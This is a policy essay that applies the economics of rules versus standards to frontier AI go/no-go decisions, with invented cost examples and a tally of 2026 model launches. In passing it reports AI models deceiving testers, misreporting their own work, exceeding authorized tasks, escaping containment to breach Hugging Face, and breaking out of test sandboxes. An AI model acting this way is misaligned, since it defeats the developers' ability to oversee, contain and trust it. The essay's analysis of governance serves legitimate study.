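# Rules or Judgment for Frontier AI Decisions: How Often They Are Made and When the Evidence Arrives

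## Frontier model decisions, rules and standards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The few companies that build such models must decide, for each one, whether to keep training it, whether to let their own staff use it, whether to release it, and what safeguards to apply. They can write down in advance the criteria that will settle these decisions, or judge each model when it is ready. Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards. In the economic analysis of law, the well-developed answer is that rules suit frequent and similar cases, while standards suit rare or varied ones.

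OpenAI faced one such decision in September 2026, over whether to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She told the Wall Street Journal that it had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, though The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the Journal did not name them. OpenAI withheld the model. Press reports called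 this a cancellation, but OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) speaks of "holding back" models when the company needs more time, so it may turn out to be a delay.

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had taken a middle course with GPT-6 Astra by releasing it under restrictions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes expert-led testing in which the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and chained them together to run commands on the host machine. It similarly compromised a hardened operating system, going from an unprivileged account to full control. OpenAI concluded that the model had crossed "Critical", a danger level in the company's own safety policy, but released it anyway. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations would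 get it first. A danger rating alone evidently does not determine what happens to a model, since OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating for cyberattacks but withheld its successor for overstepping its tasks and misreporting its own work.

### Who decides, and what

A frontier decision is a developer's or regulator's choice about whether to continue training a frontier model, deploy it internally or release it, or about what safeguards to set for it. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call the most important of these "go/no-go decisions" and think that much of the risk from frontier AI could come from a small number of them.

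Developers make several decisions about a frontier model before they release it. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Decisions to stop or resume training come up during the research stage. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for developers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then paused some training for two weeks, held certain larger runs for longer, and restarted one large run on 28 August under new security requirements. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a network configuration flaw to get limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

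Whether to let employees use a model is a separate decision, since an internal model may have access to code repositories and company systems. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test of the model's behavior that must come before internal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment. Developers also have to choose safeguards, which can use a lot of compute. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

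Developers make nearly all of these decisions themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the company's determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Governments have mostly required assessment and disclosure and left the decision to release with the company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet such requirements under Californian and EU law. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports a possible large exception, in which the US government cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, but a personal blog is weak evidence for such a major event.

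### Frameworks, thresholds and if-then commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on capability thresholds, safeguards and who decides. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Developers revise these policies often. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Anthropic had already rewritten its policy that year, and its August Risk Report lists revisions to two thresholds. Anthropic also keeps a roadmap of dated goals, one of which was to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set that goal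 in February with a target date of January 2027 and completed it in October. Developers also write separate documents for legal compliance, and these can be weaker. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes a complaint by the critic Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in advance, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues compare it with two other measures. A compute threshold is a set amount of calculation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act. Compute is easy to measure and forecast, but it is only loosely related to danger, so they would use it only as a first filter. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure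 that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In principle, risk is the right measure for AI too, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer has met even a capability threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that model to be short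 of the threshold and called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they show how much such a determination can depend on estimates. In an earlier filing, summarized in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic had conceded that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration straight away.

Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model reaches a given capability must have certain safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI acted on one before it released GPT-6 Astra. It determined that Astra models might have a critical level of cyber capability, so it required its strictest security for all work involving them. A significant number of training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until they could meet the new requirements. Because the trigger was a possible capability, the commitment took effect sooner than if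 it had required a confirmed finding. A commitment can also define its trigger precisely, as a score on a particular test, but require only adequate mitigation in response, so somebody still has to work out what is adequate.

### What separates a rule from a standard

The definitions of rule and standard used here come from *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow. A rule is a requirement whose content somebody settles before the case arises, leaving only facts to find. A standard is a requirement in general terms, whose content somebody settles when judging the case. For example, a rule might forbid driving faster than 55 miles per hour on an expressway, while a standard might forbid driving there at an excessive speed. Under the rule, lawmakers have already decided what counts as too fast, so a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. Under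 the standard, the court must also decide what speed was excessive.

Kaplow (1997) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that the difference between rules and standards is one of degree. A law against releasing "hazardous" substances into the water supply leaves a good deal open. But if everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the law works almost like a rule that incorporated the study. A law is more rule-like the more of its content people have in advance, whatever its wording.

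This makes it hard to classify what OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company set pass marks for its evaluations before running them, it applied a rule. If its reviewers compared the results with the previous model's and concluded that they were not good enough, it applied a standard, even if the word used was "bar". Jain also said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which sounds more like a standard but is far from conclusive.

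*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) defines a rule differently, as a law that attaches a determinate result to one or more triggering facts, such as driving above 65 miles per hour. This definition usually picks out the same laws as Kaplow's, but not always. Suppose a review committee sees a model score 43% on a test of dangerous ability and then adopts a cut-off of 40%. The cut-off is a rule under Korobkin's definition because it is as determinate as a speed limit. Under Kaplow's, the committee judged this model by a standard, because it chose the cut-off after seeing the score, and made a rule for the next model. Kaplow describes legal precedent in the same way. His definition is the better one for asking whether late evidence favors judgment, because it depends only on timing.

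It follows that a rule need not be crude, nor a standard subtle. Kaplow treats the precision of a law, meaning how finely it distinguishes one sort of behavior from another, as a separate matter. People tend to assume that standards are more precise because they leave every factor open to consideration. That would be true only if judges had unlimited time and money. Tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if someone asked it, with no further guidance, how much tax a person should pay. The same four combinations are available for frontier models, as these invented examples show:

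| | Simple | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Release no model that scores above 40% on one named cyber test. | Release no model that exceeds set scores on twenty named tests, with lower limits for versions that can use tools. |
| **Standard** | Release no "unduly dangerous" model; reviewers look only at its cyber results. | Release no "unduly dangerous" model; reviewers weigh its capabilities, behavior, safeguards and likely users. |

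Someone who says that frontier models are too complicated for rules may only have shown that they are too complicated for simple ones.

### Before the model, at decision time, and afterwards

There are three points when someone can settle what a requirement demands of a particular model. The first is before the model exists, when a company writes its framework or a legislature passes a law. The second is decision time, the period after the model's evaluation and before the decision takes effect. The third is after release, perhaps after harm, when a court or an investigator looks back.

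Legal writers who speak of giving a law content "ex post" usually mean after the act, when the chemical is already in the river. People who want judgment in frontier decisions usually mean at decision time, when the test results are in and the model has not been released. Kaplow's analysis concerns law that influences conduct through the consequences people will face afterwards. He notes that for licenses and injunctions, the difference between early and late formulation "may be moot", because a definitive answer comes before the conduct either way. A decision to release a model is more like a license than a speeding ticket. Two of his concerns still apply to it. One is whether to answer a question once for a whole class of cases or again in each case. The other is the effect on earlier choices, since a developer that knows the requirements in advance may train a different model.

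Confusing the time of a decision with its aftermath makes judgment look better informed than it is. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (sealed computing environments) alone to contain highly capable models. An investigator looking back has that lesson, but reviewers who had to decide at the start of July whether the sandbox was good enough did not have it, however careful they were, because the breach itself was the evidence. The argument that standards are better because a judge sees how things turned out therefore does not apply to those reviewers. The same confusion can also make standards look less predictable than they are. Drivers may not learn what a standard requires until after they have driven, but a release committee gives its answer before the model goes out.

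### The argument for judgment

The case for leaving frontier decisions to judgment at decision time runs as follows.

1. Working out a rule in advance takes effort, and the effort pays off only if enough similar cases come up. (This is roughly Kaplow's result about frequency.)
2. Frontier decisions are rare, and each model differs from the last.
3. The decisive evidence comes late, once there is a model to test.
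4. People who judge at decision time can use that evidence, whereas people who wrote a rule before the model existed could not.
5. Therefore judgment at decision time, under a standard, is better than a rule.

Rarity and late evidence support the conclusion independently. Even if frontier decisions turned out to be frequent, a developer might still learn something from each model's tests that no earlier drafter could have known. Premise 3 must claim that this late evidence bears on what the requirement should be, as it would if testing revealed a kind of danger the drafters had never considered. It isn't enough that test scores arrive late. A radar reading also arrives after the speed limit is set, but the limit still works because the reading only shows whether a driver complied.

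One objection to the argument is conflict of interest. The people judging at decision time usually work for the company that stands to gain from release, and being free to use late evidence also lets them explain it away. Koessler and colleagues give preventing such motivated reasoning as a reason to fix an acceptable level of risk beforehand. The other objection is catastrophic stakes. If a dangerous model could do irreversible harm, a miss (allowing a dangerous model) may be vastly worse than a false alarm (blocking or burdening a safe one). The effort saved by not drafting a rule may then be trivial next to the harm a good rule would have prevented, even if the rule applied only once.

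## Why frequency favors rules in Kaplow's model

The argument for judgment starts from the premise that a rule is worth making only if enough similar cases come up. That premise comes from a model in Kaplow's 1992 article. Kaplow supposes that lawmakers could give a rule or a standard the same content, and compares the costs of each and how people behave under it. Because the content is the same, the comparison depends mostly on how many times somebody would have to work out that content if there were no rule.

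### Ehrlich and Posner, and Diver

Kaplow credits two earlier works with several of his points. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Ehrlich and Posner sorted the effects of more and less precise laws into costs and benefits. Diver adapted their classification to government agencies in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983).

Diver's main example is an American rule that nobody may pilot a commercial airplane after turning 60. A lawmaker could instead ban any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables of disqualifying combinations of factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. The age limit is the clearest, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The ban on unreasonable risk looks closest to what the lawmaker wants, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables may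 be both clear and accurate, but they are hard to use. Since no version is best in every respect, Diver would choose by total cost. That total depends on how well people comply, how many people the law wrongly catches or lets off, and what it takes to write and apply the law.

Frequency matters mainly for the cost of applying the law. When Diver studied civil penalties at four agencies, the one with the most cases, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had the clearest penalty standard. He expects the same pattern in licensing. Governments decide fairly rarely whether to let a new competitor into a market, and each decision is complicated, so he expects the criteria to be vague. He expects clear criteria for driver's licenses, because governments issue huge numbers of them and no single license matters much to society.

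Diver's "precision" covers both detail and timing, which Kaplow treats separately. In Kaplow's terms, the age limit is a simple rule, the tables are a detailed rule, and the ban on unreasonable risk is a standard.

### Lawmakers, actors and authorities

In the earlier example of the law against releasing hazardous substances into the water supply, lawmakers act first. A rule takes them more work to draft than a standard, because they have to find out which substances are hazardous and list them, while a standard only has to forbid "hazardous" releases.

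Next, each firm decides whether to get advice, and then what to do. Under a rule, its adviser looks the substance up in the list. Under a standard, the adviser has to predict what an authority would conclude about the substance, which takes more work. A firm can also skip the advice and act on its best guess.

Finally, an authority applies the law to what firms have done, which in the model happens only when harm occurs. Under a rule, the authority has to establish what the firm released, and under a standard it also has to determine whether that substance is hazardous.

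The model needs five quantities:

- *n* is the number of actors (here, firms) who face the question;
- *k* is the extra cost of drafting a rule rather than a standard;
- *c* is the extra cost of advice under a standard, for each actor who takes it;
- *e* is the extra cost of enforcing a standard, for each case that reaches the authority;
- *p* is the probability that a given actor causes harm, and so that there is a case at all.

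Each of the three costs is the difference in cost between the two forms, so the model leaves out anything that costs the same under both, such as testing a water sample.

Whether a firm takes advice depends on what it stands to gain from the release. Kaplow explains in his later encyclopedia entry that people with little to gain will tend to abstain, people with a lot to gain will go ahead without advice, and people in between will get advice first. To use invented numbers, suppose a firm thinks there is an even chance that its substance is hazardous, and that releasing a hazardous substance would cost it $2 million in expected liability. Releasing the substance without advice would therefore cost it $1 million on average, so it will do so only if the release is worth more than that. If the release is worth $0.5 million, the firm will abstain without advice. With advice, it will go ahead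 if the substance turns out to be harmless, which is half the time, so the advice is worth $0.25 million. If advice costs $0.1 million under a rule and $0.3 million under a standard, the firm will take it only under the rule.

The same calculation sorts other firms into three groups. Firms whose release is worth between $0.6 million and $1.4 million take advice under either form of law. Those whose release is worth between $0.2 million and $0.6 million, or between $1.4 million and $1.8 million, take it only under a rule. The rest never take it. These groups correspond to Kaplow's three cases, in which everybody takes advice, people take it only under a rule, or nobody takes it.

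### When a rule costs more

Suppose everybody takes advice. People then know what the law requires under either form, so they behave in the same way and do the same amount of harm. Only the legal costs differ. The rule costs an extra *k*, once. The standard costs an extra *c* for each of the *n* actors, plus an extra *e* for each of the *np* cases that one would expect to reach the authority. So the rule is the more expensive form if

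*k* > *nc* + *npe*

or, rearranged, if *n* is less than *k*/(*c* + *pe*). This is the result behind the claim that frequency favors rules. Lawmakers pay for the rule once however many people it governs, while the cost of the standard grows with every additional actor.

If nobody takes advice, people act on their best guesses. Kaplow assumes these guesses are the same under a rule and a standard, so behavior is again the same. With no advice to pay for, *c* disappears, and the rule is more expensive if *k* > *npe*. When harm is unlikely, it can take a great many actors to make the rule less expensive than the standard.

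Behavior changes only when people take advice under a rule but not under a standard. A rule then has a further benefit, because people who know what the law requires make better decisions. Kaplow stresses this advantage, since a standard that gets its content only after people have acted cannot guide those who did not predict it. Let *a* be the cost of advice under a rule, and *b* the average benefit of the better decision that results. Leaving aside any fall in the number of cases, the rule is now worse overall if

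*k* > *n*(*b* − *a*) + *npe*.

*b* − *a* must be positive, or people would not pay for advice under the rule, and less than *c*, or they would have paid for it under the standard too. So the advantage of a rule is larger here than when nobody takes advice, but smaller than when everybody does. It is a little surprising that better behavior adds less than cheaper legal advice, but anyone for whom the better behavior was worth more than *c* would have obtained it under the standard too.

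That reasoning requires people to gain from advice exactly what society gains. Kaplow says they do in the simplest case, where those who cause harm always pay for it and adjudication has no predictable errors. If firms could avoid paying for some of the harm they cause, society might gain far more than *c* from better decisions that no firm would pay to make.

When everybody takes advice, the inequality does not include the size of the harm. A chemical that could poison a city and one that could discolor a pond have the same break-even point if the legal costs and the probability of harm are the same, because the law has the same content whether it is a rule or a standard, and informed people obey it equally well. Higher stakes can still matter if they change behavior or make it worthwhile to spend more on getting the content right.

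### An invented example with 17 actors

Suppose that working out the law's content costs $5 million, whether lawmakers do it in advance (*k*) or an authority does it in a case (*e*). Advice costs an extra $0.2 million under a standard, and each actor has a 2% chance of causing harm. If everybody takes advice, the standard adds $0.3 million per actor, made up of $0.2 million for advice and $0.1 million (2% of $5 million) for expected enforcement. The total is $4.8 million for 16 actors, which is less than the rule's $5 million, but $5.1 million for 17, so the rule is cheaper when there are 17 or more actors.

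Only a third of the saving comes from enforcement. If nobody takes advice, each actor adds just $0.1 million to the saving, so the rule and the standard cost the same at 50 actors, and the rule is cheaper above that.

The result also depends on how often a case reaches the authority. If harm had a 20% chance instead of 2%, each actor would add $1.2 million and the rule would be cheaper from the fifth actor onward. If an authority had to examine every act, as it would where people need approval first, *p* would in effect be 1. Each actor would then add $5.2 million, and a rule would be worth drafting even for one actor. That last result assumes *k* is no larger than *e*, which favors the rule because someone who drafts in advance may have to consider many possibilities, whereas someone deciding a case has to consider only that case.

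The number *n* counts actors who raise the same question, who may be far fewer than those subject to the same law. Kaplow gives the example of negligence. Accidents are common, but they happen in so many ways that any particular kind may be rare. A lawmaker who tried to provide for every kind would do a lot of work on accidents that never happen. Suppose the 17 firms in the example above release 17 different chemicals, each needing its own $5 million study. A full set of rules would cost $85 million, while the standard would still cost only $5.1 million. If one study could cover all 17 chemicals, the rule would again be cheaper. So judging whether 17 decisions are a lot, whether about chemicals or about frontier models, requires knowing how much of the work on one carries over to the next.

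### Precedent

The argument so far assumes that each authority applying a standard works out the answer afresh. Courts often avoid this by following earlier decisions. If the first decision binds all later ones, the standard becomes a rule, and the extra enforcement cost arises only once.

When nobody takes advice, this removes most of the reason to prefer a rule, because a standard costs at most an extra *e* in total, however many actors there are. In the example, *e* equals *k*, so a rule is never cheaper. A standard has a slight advantage, because a case may never arise, and if one does, the expense comes later.

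When everybody takes advice, precedent helps much less, because each actor still pays *c* until the first case arrives. With a 2% chance of harm per actor, one would expect to wait for the 50th actor. By then, actors would have spent an extra $10 million on predicting what the authority would say, which is twice the cost of just writing the rule. With *n* actors, the expected extra cost of the standard is

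[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] × (*c*/*p* + *e*).

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the *n* actors causes a case. The term in round brackets is the expected cost if actors kept arriving until one caused a case, which is $15 million here. The formula gives just under $5 million with 20 actors and about $5.2 million with 21. Precedent therefore moves the break-even point only from the 17th actor to the 21st.

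If people take advice only under a rule, without one they guess until a case settles the question. The interim cost is then poor decisions rather than advisers' fees, so *b* − *a* replaces *c* in the formula. The table shows the results with *b* − *a* set at $0.1 million.

| Who takes advice | Rule cheaper from, without precedent | Rule cheaper from, with binding precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 51st actor | Never |
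| People under a rule only | 26th actor | 35th actor |
| Everybody | 17th actor | 21st actor |

Precedent is least useful where harm is rare, because few cases arise to create it. If the chance of harm were one in a thousand and everybody took advice, the rule would be cheaper from the 25th actor onward, with or without precedent. Relying on lawsuits over harm for guidance also has the drawback that somebody has to suffer the harm first.

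These figures favor precedent because they assume that the authority decides before the next actor comes along and that one decision settles the matter completely. Real cases can take years, and their rulings often leave room for argument about what they cover. In the meantime, people would keep paying for advice or guessing, so the true break-even point would lie somewhere between the two columns.

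### How much effort each decision deserves

The calculations above treat *k* and *e* as given, but lawmakers and courts can decide how thoroughly to study a question. In a less quoted result, Kaplow finds that the best amount of effort at each stage rises with the frequency and importance of the conduct. The more people a rule governs, the more work its drafters should put into it. A firm that will release the same chemical every week should buy better advice than one that will release it once. A court should take more care when its decision will bind many later cases.

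To choose between rules and standards, it helps to compare drafting a rule with hearing a single case. Suppose 500 people each have a 2% chance of causing harm, so ten cases are expected. Cases set no precedent, but everyone correctly predicts what the authority will decide. An extra dollar of research on a rule improves the law for all 500 people, so it is worth spending if each gains more than a fifth of a cent. Under a standard, the same improvement requires repeating the research in each of the ten cases, which costs ten dollars and is worth it only if each person gains more than two cents. Drafters should therefore research a rule much more thoroughly than a court should research a single case.

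More generally, a rule justifies more work than a single hearing if the expected number of cases, *np*, is greater than 1. With 17 actors and a 2% chance of harm each, *np* is 0.34. A rule is already cheaper at that point if the content is the same, but a hearing would justify more work than the rule because nobody will probably ever have to hold one.

For common conduct, rules may well be more precise than standards in practice. Kaplow observes that in an ordinary negligence dispute with modest stakes, the parties won't commission a series of expert studies and the court won't spend much time on every possibility. Lawmakers writing for thousands of such disputes can afford the studies. The detail doesn't have to burden everyone, either. If a government writes complicated rules about which routes trucks may use for hazardous cargo, most drivers can ignore them because they never carry any.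 The few who carry it regularly, whose behavior matters most, will learn the rules.

For rare conduct, the same reasoning favors spending less on the rule, and a rough rule may be better than none. In the earlier example, everybody takes advice and there is no precedent. If lawmakers spend only $0.5 million on a rough rule, and its roughness costs society $0.1 million per actor compared with the detailed standard, then with three actors the rough rule costs $0.8 million in total and the standard costs $0.9 million. The rough rule is cheaper from the third actor, while the careful rule needed 17 actors. Whether a rough rule is good enough depends on how expensive its mistakes are, and for some kinds of conduct they would cost far more than $0.1 million per actor.

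### What the model assumes

Kaplow assumes that people know roughly what legal advice is worth to them and that they follow the law when the sanction makes it worthwhile. He also compares a rule and a standard that are equally detailed, so that neither has an advantage just from being more complicated.

The basic inequality also leaves out how long a rule lasts. In *On the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, a later model of how detailed legislation should be, the best level of detail depends partly on how quickly laws go out of date and how much litigation there is. In the 17-actor example, suppose the list of chemicals becomes useless after every ten actors and lawmakers must repeat the whole study. They would spend $5 million for each group of ten, while the standard would cost $3 million, so the rule would be more expensive even with a thousand actors. A revision that cost only $1 million,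 though, would be well worth making. The relevant frequency is therefore the number of similar cases that come up before the rule goes out of date.

Kaplow's most important assumption is that the people who write the rule and the people who apply the standard would arrive at the same content, without bias on either side. Kaplow needs this assumption to isolate the effect of timing, because it leaves only the questions of how much it costs to work out the content and who knows it when they act. If the assumption fails, the rule and the standard can require different things, and that difference may matter much more than a difference in legal fees.

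Suppose lawmakers know less than the later authority, and their rule is therefore worse by an amount *d* per actor. The rule now costs *k* + *nd*, and the standard still costs *n*(*c* + *pe*). In the example, the rule saves $0.3 million per actor in advice and enforcement. If *d* is $0.1 million, the rule still costs less than the standard, but only once there are at least 26 actors. If *d* is $0.3 million, it cancels the saving, and the rule costs more however many actors there are. Above $0.3 million, higher frequency favors the standard, because each additional case repeats the lawmakers' mistake.

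Bias in the later authority has the opposite effect. If its decisions are worse than the rule by $0.7 million per actor, because it favors the firms it judges or for any other reason, the rule saves $1 million per actor and is cheaper from the sixth actor on. Both differences could easily be larger than the legal costs that Kaplow set out to compare.

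## Are frontier model decisions rare?

The argument for judgment depends on the assumptions that frontier decisions are rare and that each model differs from the last. Developers publish enough about their models for anyone to test the first assumption by counting the decisions.

### Fourteen launches in ten months

Between February and early November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched major models at least 14 times. The table includes models released only to selected customers and counts models launched together as one launch.

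| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6; Claude Sonnet 4.6 | |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Claude Sonnet 5 | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1; Claude Opus 5.5; Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | |
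| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | |

Most of the dates come from system cards, the technical reports that developers publish with their models, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Sonnet 4.6 was Anthropic's second major launch in less than two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 launches with improved coding and expanded developer tools* (2026). Over the whole period, the two companies averaged about one launch every three weeks. Haiku 5.5 is a borderline case because Anthropic (2026) describes it on its Transparency Hub as not at the frontier. It is on the list because the company still had to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards.

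Each launch involves several determinations. Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons (the CB-1 threshold), whether it could stand in for scarce experts in developing new ones (CB-2), and whether it could replace or dramatically speed up top AI researchers. It also rates the risk that the model will behave in ways the company did not intend. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated Sol, Terra and Luna as High in the first two areas and below High in the third, so that launch required nine determinations. The table contains 16 separate models, since each Fable and Mythos pair is one model with two sets of safeguards. At three threshold questions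 per model, that makes about 48 determinations.

The real total is higher. The table omits Google DeepMind, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's releases before July, such as GPT-5.4. It also omits decisions not to release a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra. It counts each staged release only once, including GPT-5.6, which OpenAI gave to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request before releasing it more broadly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes access programs through which organizations can apply for the version with looser safeguards, and each application requires another decision.

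Models that never leave the company are harder to count. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model, Model 2, heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes another unreleased model, Model 1, which Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely even inside the company. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so counting only launches can miss some of the most important decisions.

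Developers also have to decide when to resume training. OpenAI made at least three such decisions in the late summer and autumn of 2026, when it ended its two-week pause, restarted its large run and ended its 11-day stop. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in training on higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practices and earns rewards. The company resumed most of this training, but kept some environments paused until someone could review them by hand and others until it had a better automated monitor. One pause can therefore lead to several decisions to resume.

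### Two meanings of "rare"

Kaplow's argument depends on decisions being rare in the sense that any particular scenario is unlikely to come up. In his example of negligence, accidents are common but any particular kind may be rare. A supporter of judgment can fairly say that frontier decisions are still rare in the sense that few come up, since fourteen launches, or even 48 determinations, is far fewer than the number of speeding tickets.

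A company that trains a model for sale will have to decide whether to release it, so there will certainly be occasions to apply release criteria.

Rules written in advance may still go to waste if the drafters prepare for the wrong cases. A company might spend months on criteria for a model that can design pathogens, then find that its next model is no better at biology but much less truthful about what it has done. The frequency that matters is the number of decisions in each scenario, meaning a group of cases similar enough for one answer to settle them all. It also matters whether the drafters can predict which scenarios will come up.

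### An invented example with 40 scenarios

Suppose it costs $1 million to settle what to do in one scenario, whether in advance or when a model is ready. Settling it late adds $0.2 million to each decision, because engineers, testers and customers have to prepare without knowing the answer. Under a standard without precedent, a company that makes twelve decisions a year works out each answer afresh, so its decisions cost 12 × $1.2 million, or $14.4 million a year.

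The cost of a rule depends on how many scenarios it has to cover. A rule that has to cover 40 scenarios costs $40 million, and one that has to cover five costs $5 million. The rule is cheaper than the standard if it needs to cover no more than 14 scenarios, so knowing that the company makes twelve decisions a year is not enough to tell which is cheaper.

Even the $40 million rule would pay for itself at the 34th decision, but at twelve decisions a year that would take almost three years, which is a long time for such a rule to last. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the interval between Anthropic's risk reports as three to six months, and the August 2026 report already listed new versions of the thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons.

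Suppose the company publishes its determinations and follows them in later cases of the same kind. If the twelve decisions fall into five scenarios, it has to work out only five answers, which costs 5 × $1.2 million, or $6 million. If each decision is a different scenario, following precedent saves no money.

| What happens | Rule | Standard without precedent | Standard with precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
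| Drafters prepare for five scenarios, and all five arise | $5 million | $14.4 million | $6 million |
| Drafters prepare for 40 scenarios, and five arise | $40 million | $14.4 million | $6 million |
| Drafters prepare for 40 scenarios, and twelve arise | $40 million | $14.4 million | $14.4 million |

Repeated decisions favor a rule, but they also let precedent make a standard cheaper. If the drafters know the right five scenarios, the rule still costs less, but precedent cuts its advantage from $9.4 million to $1 million. The drafters also have to predict much more accurately, because preparing for a sixth scenario would make the costs equal. Without precedent, they could prepare for 14 and still save money.

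These figures assume that people can rely on the published determinations. If the reasons are too vague, everyone still has to prepare for an unknown answer in all twelve cases, and the standard costs $7.4 million. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In an exercise where expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees with Anthropic that the model fell short of CB-2, but wants to know what higher score would have reached it. Outsiders can't tell whether a 4 or an 8 would have been enough.

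### How similar the cases are

Anthropic already settles many cases by comparing a model with an earlier one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and its *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. It found that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 or the AI research threshold, so it reached the same conclusion for the less capable Sonnet 5.5. Precedent is supposed to save work, and it did for Haiku 5.5. Because that model was not at the frontier, Anthropic tested its chemical and biological abilities only with automated tests, without human experts or participants.

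If a model falls short of a threshold, a weaker model presumably does too. Once a developer has treated one model as past a threshold, it will tend to treat stronger ones the same way. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI treated a GPT-5 model as High in biology and chemistry "similarly to ChatGPT agent", an earlier product. This leaves open whether a stronger model has passed a threshold that no earlier model has.

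There were twelve threshold questions across Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Earlier determinations had largely settled eight of them: CB-1 for all four models, and CB-2 and AI research for Sonnet and Haiku. Only the other four, CB-2 and AI research for Mythos and Opus, were still substantially open.

Developers also reuse tests, which makes models easier to compare. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a set of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. For AI research, Anthropic thinks a model able to substitute for its research staff would score 85% on an internal set of engineering problems, so the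 company is already close to having a rule. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%.

Drafters can also sometimes foresee the right questions years ahead. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before any model approached the cyber capabilities that the company found in Astra in 2026.

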